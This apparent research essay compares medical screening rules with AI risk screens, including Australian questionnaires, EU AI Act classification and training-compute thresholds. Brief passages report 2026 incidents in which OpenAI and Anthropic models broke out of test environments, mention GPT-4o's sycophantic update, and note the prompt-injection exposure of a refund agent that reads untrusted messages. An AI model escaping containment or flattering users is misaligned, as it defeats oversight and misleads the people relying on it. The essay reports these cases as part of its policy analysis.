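In one trial, screening with qSOFA seems to have saved lives. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia adopted electronic screening at different times between 2019 and 2021, and a positive score sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts. Patients without sepsis benefited too, probably because the score picks up other kinds of deterioration. The hospitals also trained their staff and gave them feedback, so the alerts may not account for the whole reduction.

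The trial and the guidelines are compatible. The alerts drew attention to some patients, and the staff presumably kept watching the others as before. A screen with low sensitivity can help as an extra alarm, but it becomes dangerous when people treat a negative result as a reason to stop looking.

### Rules against doctors' own judgement

A rule can have high sensitivity and still be no better than the judgement of the person using it. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that applied both a rule and clinicians' judgement to the same patients. The studies included 25 rules and 13 conditions and allowed 46 comparisons. The reviewers compared the share of all patients each method cleared and the share of those cleared patients who had the disease.

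In 36 comparisons the share of missed cases was about the same, and in nine of these the rule cleared more patients. The rule missed more in eight comparisons. It missed less in two, but only by flagging more people. In no comparison did a rule both miss less and clear more. These are some of the individual results:

| Condition and rule | Patients | Rule: sensitivity / specificity | Clinicians: sensitivity / specificity |
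|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle or foot fracture in adults, Ottawa | 647 | 98% / 26% | 98% / 66% |
| Ankle or foot fracture in children, Ottawa | 80 | 100% / 30% | 65% / 76% |
| Blood clot in the lung, PERC | 8,138 | 96% / 25% | 71% / 69% |
| Head injury in children, CHALICE | 1,065 | 89% / 57% | 95% / 86% |
| Bacteria in the blood, Leibovici's rule | 257 | 97% / 60% | 53% / 84% |

In three of the five rows, the rule caught more cases and raised more false alarms than the clinicians did. Sanders and colleagues think that such differences mostly reflect different cut-offs. The PERC rule clears only patients with none of its warning signs, while the clinicians in that study counted patients as low-risk if they put the chance of a clot below 15%. A lower cut-off would have brought the clinicians' results closer to the rule's.

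The clinicians did better with the adult ankles and with CHALICE, but in the ankle study they probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, which makes it easy to say that a patient doesn't need one. Across the whole review, 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

Later evidence is also unfavourable to the rules. Morgenstern describes a 2017 review of 131 studies of decision aids in an emergency medicine journal. Only 15 of the studies compared the aid with doctors' judgement, and the aid did better in about 10% of the comparisons. In a 2018 study of children with head injuries, doctors caught about as many important injuries as the PECARN rule would have, with far fewer scans. Morgenstern suspects that many doctors now know the successful rules so well that the rules have become part of their judgement.

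These results seem to contradict Dawes, who found that simple scores predicted better than human judges, but the tasks were different. Dawes's judges mostly worked from test scores and files, and an admissions committee may wait years to learn whether it chose well. An emergency doctor sees the patient in person and often learns the same day whether the judgement was right. In most of the comparisons in the 2015 review, the doctors had also filled in a structured form, which may have improved their judgement by making them check for the relevant signs.

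A manager screening AI systems seldom has such experience or feedback, so a rule may help more there than in an emergency department. Rules also make decisions more uniform across teams, some of which may lack the good judgement found in others. Nathan Kuppermann, who helped create the PECARN rules, told UC Davis Health that a standard protocol could reduce racial and ethnic differences in who gets a scan.

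### Why rules fail in new settings

A rule may be less accurate in a new hospital because the patients there may differ from those whose data were used to create it. Morgenstern gives the example of the San Francisco syncope rule, for people who have fainted. Its sensitivity was 96–98% in the first studies, closer to 90% in three later ones and 74% in another. In one of the later studies, sensitivity was 89% overall, but most of the serious events had happened while the patient was still in the emergency department, where staff could notice them without a rule. Sensitivity was 69% when those patients were excluded.

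Doctors also apply rules to patients the rules weren't designed for. The TIMI score came from a drug trial in patients already diagnosed with unstable angina or a type of heart attack. *Playing by the Rules* explains that researchers later tried it on emergency patients with any kind of chest pain, and 2.1% of those who scored zero still had a bad outcome. Holmes and colleagues excluded children with penetrating wounds, injuries more than a day old or suspected abuse, so the 98.8% sensitivity for older children doesn't apply to children in those groups. Similarly, a company can't assume that a questionnaire tested on chatbots will work for agents that make payments.

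The new setting may also have a higher base rate, which makes a low-risk result less reliable. *HEART Score in Predicting One-Month Major Adverse Cardiac Events* (Alimohammadi, Shojaee and colleagues, 2021) covers 240 patients at a Tehran hospital, 32.1% of whom had a cardiac event within a month. If the score had the same sensitivity and specificity there as in the first HEART study, 3% to 4% of low-risk patients would have an event, compared with less than 1% at a base rate of 10%. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk* (Janese, Byun-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports a raised risk at one urban US hospital among patients with a score of 3, whom the usual cut-off classes as low-risk.

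A rule's effect depends on what people were doing before. PECARN flagged 55% of the children in the 2024 study. A hospital that scans nearly everyone could cut its scans by following the rule, but one that already scans few children could scan more if its doctors scanned every flagged child. According to Morgenstern, scans fell from 21% to 15% of children when one US hospital introduced the rule, but rose from 7.3% to 8.4% in an Italian study, which could be chance.

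Morgenstern also reports a randomised trial of a Canadian rule meant to reduce head scans. The share of patients scanned rose from 63% to 76% in the hospitals that adopted the rule and from 68% to 74% in the others. The larger rise in the hospitals that adopted the rule could be due to chance, but the rule failed to reduce scanning. A company whose engineers already examine risky systems carefully could likewise find that a questionnaire adds work without catching anything new.

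### What the successful rules had, and how AI compares

The Ottawa and PECARN researchers had a clearly defined outcome, many observed cases, quick feedback and a cause that stays the same from year to year. Routine failures in common uses of AI can meet the first three of these conditions, but rare and severe failures meet few, if any.

A radiologist can usually say whether a bone is broken, and PECARN's definition of an important injury let different hospitals count the same thing. Some AI harms have similar definitions, such as the four-fifths rule, which gives auditors a number to check in hiring software. But there is no comparable agreement on when a model is dangerous enough to count as a positive case, and assessors who test it with different amounts of effort may reach different answers.

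The small number of cases is a bigger obstacle. If 2% of AI systems are dangerous, researchers would need about 10,600 systems to find as many dangerous ones as there were injured children in the 2024 PECARN study. Full assessments at $200,000 each would cost $2.1 billion. At the same 2% rate, the 3,611 uses of AI that US federal agencies reported for 2025 would include only about 72 dangerous ones. There are no cases of a catastrophe that has never happened, but data on everyday failures are much easier to get. For example, pymetrics' software scored 4.2 million applications.

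Doctors learn within an hour or two whether a rule was right about an ankle, and within a few days whether it was right about a child's head injury. A customer may notice a chatbot's false refund promise just as quickly, but researchers found the adverse impact of pymetrics' software only by analysing years of applications. A model that could help with a cyberattack may do no harm for a long time because nobody has tried to use it that way. Its clean record is then weak evidence that the screen was right to clear it, whereas a child who is well a week after a fall has almost certainly escaped a serious brain injury.

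Above all, AI lacks stability. Ankles still break the way they did when researchers devised the Ottawa rules, and few patients hide their symptoms to avoid an X-ray. But developers replace AI models within months, attackers look for new ways to use them, and the owner of a risky system may adjust the answers on a form. The PECARN researchers enrolled their first children in 2004 and finished collecting data for the second validation in 2021. If an AI screen took 17 years to test, the systems it was used on by then would hardly resemble those in the original data.

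## Do short questionnaires sort AI uses correctly?

Governments in Australia and the EU have written several short screens for AI uses. None has been tested nearly as thoroughly as the Ottawa or PECARN rules. The screens combine answers in different ways and can give different results for the same system.

### Seven questions, where any "yes" counts

Australia's seven screening questions first appeared in the National AI Centre's *AI screening tool* (2025). In paraphrase, they are:

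1. Does the system handle personal, sensitive or confidential information?
2. Does it deal directly with users, with a lot of freedom in how it responds and no meaningful human oversight?
3. Does it act on its own at scale, or would people find it hard to keep control and step in?
4. Does it make or support decisions about people who are vulnerable, marginalised or underrepresented?
5. Does it work in a regulated area, or could it have legal effects on someone?
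6. Would people find it hard to contest or reverse a wrong decision, or to get redress for it?
7. Does it serve many purposes, or could users easily adapt it to new ones?

If every answer is "no", the organisation follows its usual procedure for adopting AI. If any answer is "yes", the guide recommends consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning.

Almost any current AI product will get a "yes" to at least one question, because the examples under the questions include customers' personal data and systems that run on general-purpose language models. Even the Australian Government's example of a lower-risk use, a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings, would probably collect names and phone numbers. Read literally, the questions flag it along with the system that handles refunds. Most of the sorting therefore happens afterwards, when managers decide how much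 extra control a flagged use needs.

Organisations may also reword the questions or add their own. A hospital, for example, might add one about patients' health. These changes probably make the screen fit each organisation better, but they make it harder to pool results across organisations and measure how many dangerous uses the screen misses.

### Nine risks on a matrix

Australian government agencies use a longer screen, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*, for AI uses covered by the government's AI policy. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS, 2025), a use is covered if its failure or misuse could cause more than insignificant harm, or if it influences administrative decisions, affects the public without human review, or involves sensitive or classified data.

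For each of these uses, officials rate nine risks as low, medium or high. The risks are:

- less accessible public services
- unfair discrimination
- demeaning stereotypes
- harm to people, organisations or the environment
- privacy problems
- insecure data
- an insecure AI system
- influence on decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment
- damage to the government's reputation

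Each rating comes from a table with five levels of likelihood and five of consequence. The agency may skip the full assessment if all nine risks are rated low, but must complete it if any risk is rated medium or higher.

Only six of the table's 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence count as low risk, and none of the six involves a major or severe consequence. Even a severe harm that officials consider "rare" is rated medium, which partly answers the objection that screens ignore unlikely but catastrophic failures. Eight low ratings also can't offset a high one, whereas they could if the ratings were averaged. But these rules help only if somebody thinks of the severe outcome.

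The ratings also reflect controls that a team has planned but not yet built. A team with a medium rating may change the use or its controls until the official in charge of the assessment accepts that every risk is low. This is a good result if the team limits what the system can do, but promising human review takes almost no effort at this stage. A senior sponsor has to endorse the decision to skip the full assessment, which gives some protection.

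*Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases* describes how the agency tested a draft of the full assessment with 21 government agencies between September and November 2024. All 21 had volunteered, and their feedback went into a revised version. Such feedback can show whether officials understand the questions, but not whether the uses they rated as low-risk were safe. *AI use case impact assessment*, which contains the current rules, requires agencies to finish assessing an in-scope use before they deploy it and to deal with existing uses by 30 April 2027.

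### The EU's list and its exemptions

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act makes a system high-risk in either of two ways. Some systems qualify through product safety law, for example as a safety component of a machine. Others qualify because their use appears on a list, in Annex III of the Act, that covers areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. For listed uses, the rule works like a fast-and-frugal tree:

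1. Is the use on the list? If not, it isn't high-risk by this route.
2. If it is, does the system profile people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about individuals? If so, it is high-risk.
3. If it doesn't, does it do only a minor task? If so, the provider can declare that it isn't high-risk. Otherwise it is.

ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists the four kinds of minor task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in decisions without replacing or influencing human judgement, and preparing for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

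In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these rules. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission reads the exemptions narrowly. They don't cover part of a larger system, such as one agent in a group of AI agents, if the system's combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

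The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, kept the exemptions. Providers who claim an exemption must still register the system in an EU database, though with less detail than before, and must document their reasoning before selling the system. The amendment also narrowed "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, a wrong classification has few legal consequences.

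### Counting to two

EU data protection law has a screen based on a count. An organisation must carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities listed nine warning signs:

- evaluating or scoring people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
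- systematic monitoring
- sensitive data
- large-scale processing
- combining data sets
- data about vulnerable people
- new technology
- processing that can keep people from exercising a right or using a service

Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment. The authorities added that one can be enough, and that an organisation with two may skip the assessment if it documents a good reason.

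A screen's errors depend heavily on how many "yes" answers it requires. Suppose a screen has seven questions, and the chance of a "yes" on each is 50% for a dangerous system and 10% for a harmless one. If the answers are independent, a dangerous system gets no "yes" with probability 0.5⁷, or 0.8%, and at most one with probability 8 × 0.5⁷, or 6.3%. The table shows the average results for 1,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous.

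| "Yes" answers needed for a flag | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 511 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 147 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 25 |

In practice, the answers to screening questions aren't independent. Systematic monitoring usually involves a lot of data, so one fact about a system can count as two warning signs, while a system with a single very dangerous feature may never reach two. The EU's list clears every use it omits, however many warning signs the system has. A matrix can allow for all of this, but its accuracy depends on how well officials guess likelihood and consequence.

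### Two verdicts on a refund agent

Suppose a retailer has a customer-service agent that runs on a general-purpose language model. It reads complaints, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to $500 without human approval.

The retailer's refund agent gets at least four "yes" answers on the Australian questions, because it handles customers' data, writes its own replies, moves money without approval and uses a general-purpose model. Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act it isn't high-risk, because customer refunds are not on the list of high-risk uses. The exemptions and the profiling rule apply only to listed uses, so neither matters here, even if the agent scores customers for signs of fraud. The retailer's main duty under the Act is to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI.

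| Version of the agent | Seven Australian questions | EU Article 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pays refunds by itself | Flagged | Not high-risk |
| An employee approves each refund | Flagged, with fewer "yes" answers | Not high-risk |
| Also ranks the retailer's job applicants | Flagged | High-risk |

The verdicts differ partly because the screens cover different harms. The AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas an agent that pays fraudsters mainly hurts the retailer. The data protection criteria would probably require an impact assessment, since the agent uses new technology and may process data on a large scale. But none of these screens has a question about messages from strangers, even though the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can act on the outside world. This is close to the combination Simon Willison warned about.

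Adding a human approver also affects the Australian and EU results differently. It can change one or two of the Australian answers to "no", although the agent's use of customer data would still get it flagged. In the EU, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission holds that a system stays in the same class whether or not a person takes part. Human involvement matters only as possible evidence that the system does no more than a minor task.

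### Can people apply the rules?

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes the use of AI in industry, ran an early test of the EU's categories. For *AI Act* (2023), its staff tried to classify 106 company systems from a public library of examples, using drafts of the law. They judged 19 to be high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not settle the other 42. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%. At those rates, an organisation with 1,000 similar systems would need between about 180 and 580 full assessments.

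The uncertainty varied by department. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were clearly high-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear. Of the 14 customer-service systems, four were high-risk, four were unclear and six were low-risk. It was often hard to decide what counts as a safety component, though the 2026 amendment may have made this easier. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* adds that the work predates the exemptions for minor tasks and that some descriptions lacked detail. The exemptions would probably clear some of the 19, but they also add terms that people can dispute.

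Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, tested whether a set of questions helps people classify AI systems under the draft law. Sixteen people who worked in AI-related fields each classified four systems using the law's text and four using a tree of 20 questions. On cases that the draft law mentions, accuracy was 65.6% with the text and 71.9% with the tree. Each figure covers 32 judgements, so the difference is two correct answers.

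Agreement between participants was poor throughout. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the tree raised agreement from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.09 on the hard ones. One reason may be that the tree's first question is whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values, and answering that requires most of a full assessment. Several participants with a background in ethics tended to classify every system as prohibited.

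For *Self-Service or Not*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) gave a web questionnaire based on the final law to 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. They watched the first 11 use it, and only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident applying the rules with it. Of the 67 who later used it alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether any of 20 product laws requires an outside body to check the system. Some people in the first group answered the questions about prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system. A risk assessor should consider misuse, but those questions concern the intended use, so the answers often led to the wrong class.

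Schnitzer and colleagues measured confidence and difficulty, not how many systems the employees classified correctly. The researchers knew of no published analysis of how well existing online tools for the AI Act work.

Software may do better than an untrained employee. *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a 2026 study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, used five language models to vote on the legal class of products from 628 German startups. Two human reviewers then checked each label and could not classify 69 startups. Among the other 559, the models flagged all 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk and 55 that they did not. Overall, 89.6% of the labels for these 559 were correct.

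No misses in 142 cases is a good result for a screen, and the rule of three puts the miss rate at about 2% or less. But the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own, which probably made them more likely to agree. Counting the 69 unclassified startups as failures would lower the accuracy to about 80%. The reviewers also ignored the exemptions for minor tasks, so some of the 142 may not legally be high-risk. Newer models may apply the law more accurately, but they can't supply facts that a startup's website leaves out.

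The same work classifies a quarter of the startups as high-risk, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers classified each startup by its riskiest product.

### When the owner gives the answers

The people who fill in these forms usually want the system to go ahead. A study for the European Commission, cited by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the AI Act for one high-risk product. The provider specifies the intended purpose, on which the classification depends, and decides whether to claim an exemption.

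Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether it is covered.

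For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to job applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, had no automated hiring tool, decided that the law didn't apply to them, or run an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits showed selection ratios above the four-fifths mark. That could be because employers with bad results didn't publish them, but the tools may also have been fair by that measure.

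A later audit, released by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, suggests that the city missed many violations. The Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. If all 17 were real and included the city's one case, the city caught 6% of them.

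Answers can also be biased toward caution. The appliedAI staff expected companies to treat a system as high-risk when in doubt. Nobody has measured which tendency is stronger. It probably depends on whether anyone checks the answers, since an employer in New York had little reason to fear giving a wrong "no".

### Is a rough screen better than none?

Supporters of questionnaires can reply that without them, many managers would never ask whom a system affects or who can stop it. As some evidence for this, Schnitzer and colleagues found that people answered with more confidence when they had a clear description of the system's purpose, functions and context. Writing that description is useful whatever result the questionnaire gives.

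A questionnaire is better than random selection for choosing which systems to assess fully only if it flags a larger share of the dangerous systems than of all systems. If the seven Australian questions flag 90% of an organisation's systems, they have to catch more than 90% of the dangerous ones to beat random selection. A list that flags 18% of systems would beat random selection if it caught a quarter of the dangerous ones, but it would still miss three-quarters of them. Even a questionnaire that beats random selection can do harm if managers pay less attention to the systems it clears, as with a negative qSOFA score.

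Nobody has published a comparison of any of these screens' results with the harm the systems later caused. The existing studies compare people's answers with each other or with an expert's reading of the law. Even a correctly classified system can be more dangerous than its legal class suggests.

The EU database could supply some of the missing evidence. After an incident involving an exempted system, officials will be able to look up its entry and ask for the provider's written reasons. They won't be able to do this for the refund agent, because a system whose use isn't on the list doesn't have to be registered.

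## Does training compute track risk?

Several laws screen general-purpose models by their training compute rather than by a questionnaire. This screens for risk only if models trained with more compute are more capable, and if more capable models are more dangerous. Researchers have measured how compute relates to capability in hundreds of models, but they have hardly any data on how capability relates to harm.

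### Estimating the number

Most outside estimates for language models use one formula. If a model has N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its developer trains it on D tokens (words or parts of words), then

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the computer does about six operations per parameter. It does about one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how the parameter should change.

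Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This matches Meta's figure, according to benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N is the number of active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips in a large training run reach perhaps 40% of full speed, so 10,000 A100s would take about 13 weeks to perform 10²⁵ operations.

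The two methods can disagree. For Llama 3-70B, Epoch AI got 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from the formula and 9.8 × 10²⁴ from the hardware, and settled on 7.9 × 10²⁴. Estimates are much rougher when a company publishes neither the parameter count nor the amount of training data. Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ from a press report that training cost under €20 million, a guess at the rental price of chips, and an assumption that the chips ran at 30% of full speed. At 25%, the estimate would be 9.4 × 10²⁴, below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵.

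Heim and Koessler think the exact method of measuring training compute isn't critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for telling apart models of different generations, but the method does matter for a model close to the cut-off. Regulators also mostly have to rely on the figures developers give them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an open letter to EU leaders asked for the means to verify the compute companies declare.

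### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Cut-off (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, as a presumption that the provider can contest |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, with further conditions | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, with a minimum training cost | Vetoed in 2024 |

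AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52* requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure in 2025 to spare local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. A lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, proposed 10²⁶.

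LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force in September. The Commission's scientific panel met in November to plan its first work, on subjects such as evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* doesn't mention the threshold.

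### From compute to capability

As developers add compute, data and parameters in the right proportions, a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen falls predictably, along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Particular abilities are harder to predict from compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which could barely do arithmetic until training passed about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Even if they are right, the jumps matter to a regulator, who cares whether a model can complete a cyberattack rather than how close it gets.

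Epoch AI compared compute with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Most models trained with less than 10²⁴ operations did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute.

Individual models deviate widely from this trend. Llama 2-70B and DeepSeek-V2 used about the same training compute (8.1 × 10²³ and 1.0 × 10²⁴), but Llama scored 25% and DeepSeek-V2, released ten months later, scored 42%. That difference is larger than the average gain from ten times the compute.

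The slope also suggests that a developer just over a threshold can get under it with little loss of capability. Cutting a training run from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 0.9 × 10²⁵ would lower the model's score on GPQA Diamond by only about one point. Heim and Koessler argue that developers can't easily get around a compute limit, because a model trained with less compute is less capable and so less risky. Their argument holds for a developer that would need to cut its compute tenfold, but not for one just over the threshold.

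The largest study of the question is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a model that answers a share y of the questions correctly, they estimated

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

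The period term covers progress that all developers share, and the developer term covers a company's own techniques. The remainder covers what is specific to one model. With the other terms fixed, ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among those from ten major developers. Differences specific to individual models accounted for 32% to 47% of the variation, depending on the sample. Even within one company and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If that spread is symmetrical, a model at the 90th percentile trained with 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations would match a typical one trained with 10²⁵.

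At the frontier, compute matters much more. Mertens and colleagues attributed to compute 77% of the score of Llama 2-70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% of the score of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last. Over the same time, the compute behind the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, whereas shared technical progress contributed a factor of only 7.5.

These two percentages describe one model each, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. The data also end in March 2025, soon after developers began to put substantial compute into training models to reason. Still, the study suggests that compute is useful for finding the few models that set new records but not for ranking the rest. Smaller models can catch up quickly. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro (after adjusting for guessing) fell 50-fold among the major developers, and about 8,000-fold when smaller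 developers are included.

### From capability to harm

Heim and Koessler give several reasons to expect more capable models to be more dangerous. Criminals can do more with these models, the models can do more damage if they pursue the wrong goals, and more people rely on them, so a failure affects more people. These arguments are sensible, but Heim and Koessler don't support them with measurements of harm. They call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

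Testing whether training compute tracks risk would require a data set that records models' training compute and the harm they caused, adjusted for how much people used them. No such data set seems to exist. The incidents of 2026, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments, can't show how the rate of harm changes with compute. Both companies are at the frontier, but they also run the most tests and give their models the most freedom to act.

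Several cases in earlier sections show that harm can vary when compute does not. Hiring software from pymetrics had an adverse impact on some applicants, although it is far below any compute threshold. OpenAI's sycophantic update changed how GPT-4o responded to users, but it is unlikely to have changed the model's total training compute much. Compute also doesn't measure safeguards. A large model with strong filters may be safer to release than a smaller one whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download and alter.

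The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. As Ansari summarises it, Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and doesn't always run in the same direction, and that much of a model's capability depends on how people use it after training. Heim and Koessler accept some of these points but think Hooker misjudged the purpose of the thresholds, which they say is only to trigger further tests. Those tests can correct false positives but not false negatives, since a risky model below the threshold may never be tested.

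Narrow biology models are the clearest case of training compute failing to track risk. EvolutionaryScale's protein model ESM3, released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The danger of such a model depends largely on which sequences it was trained on, which an operation count doesn't measure. President Biden's order addressed this with a separate threshold for biology models, a thousand times lower than its general one. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so lowering it would not cover a model that only designs proteins. Heim and Koessler reply that other regulation can partly cover risky models trained with little compute. One example would be screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would work regardless of how the buyer had designed the sequence.

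### The threshold as a medical test

Like any other screen, a compute threshold has a sensitivity and a specificity, but calculating them requires deciding which models count as positive. Under the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Benchmark performance is a rough measure of those capabilities, but not of how dangerous a model is.

Epoch AI's data include 15 models from 2023 and 2024 with both a compute estimate and a GPQA Diamond score. Four of them have estimated training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP: GPT-4, Mistral Large, GLM-4 and Llama 3.1-405B. The table shows how the threshold performs when different scores count as "capable".

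| Score that counts as capable | Capable models flagged | Sensitivity | Other models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 2 of 8 | 25% | 2 of 7 |
| 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% | 3 of 11 |
| 50% | 1 of 1 | 100% | 3 of 14 |

With a 40% threshold, the false negatives are Llama 3.1-70B and two DeepSeek models, and the false positives are GPT-4, Mistral Large and GLM-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored nine points higher than GPT-4 with about a twentieth of the compute.

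These figures probably make the threshold look worse than it was, because the sample leaves out companies that kept their compute secret. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored above 40%. If all five took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, which is likely, the threshold caught six of nine capable models, or 67%. GPT-4 counts as a false positive when compared with models from 2024, but it was the most capable model available when it came out in March 2023, and a regulator would have been right to examine it then.

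DeepSeek-R1 is the best-known miss. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025, and it performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, which according to the company uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training for R1-Zero, a sister model also built on V3, took about a fifth as much compute as V3's original training. If R1 needed a similar amount, its total was about 3.9 × 10²⁴, or two-fifths of the EU's cut-off.

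In Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, says DeepSeek has shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Whether R1 counts as a false negative still depends on several choices:

- **What counts as a positive.** R1 qualifies if that means matching the best models of January 2025. If it means being able to help cause a disaster, somebody would have to show that R1 could do so.
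- **Which parameters go into the formula.** V3 has 671 billion parameters in all. Someone who used that number instead of the active 37 billion would get 6 × 10²⁵ and flag the model, but would be counting operations that never took place.
- **Which operations count.** The total could be higher if it included failed experiments, or the compute behind any training data that other models had written.

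Out-Law said it was highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a model like DeepSeek's as a systemic risk, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. That would correct the compute threshold's failure to flag R1, but only because R1 was famous. The Commission might not notice an equally capable model that few people had heard of.

### What the count leaves out

The essay in which Epoch AI discusses R1-Zero, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, argues that compute has become a worse proxy since the EU drafted its law. At that time, the initial training on large amounts of text, called pre-training, took 90–99% of a model's training compute. Later methods have added a lot of capability for relatively few operations. (Google is one of the companies that the thresholds regulate, which is a reason to read the essay with some care, though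 the Commission has said much the same about DeepSeek.)

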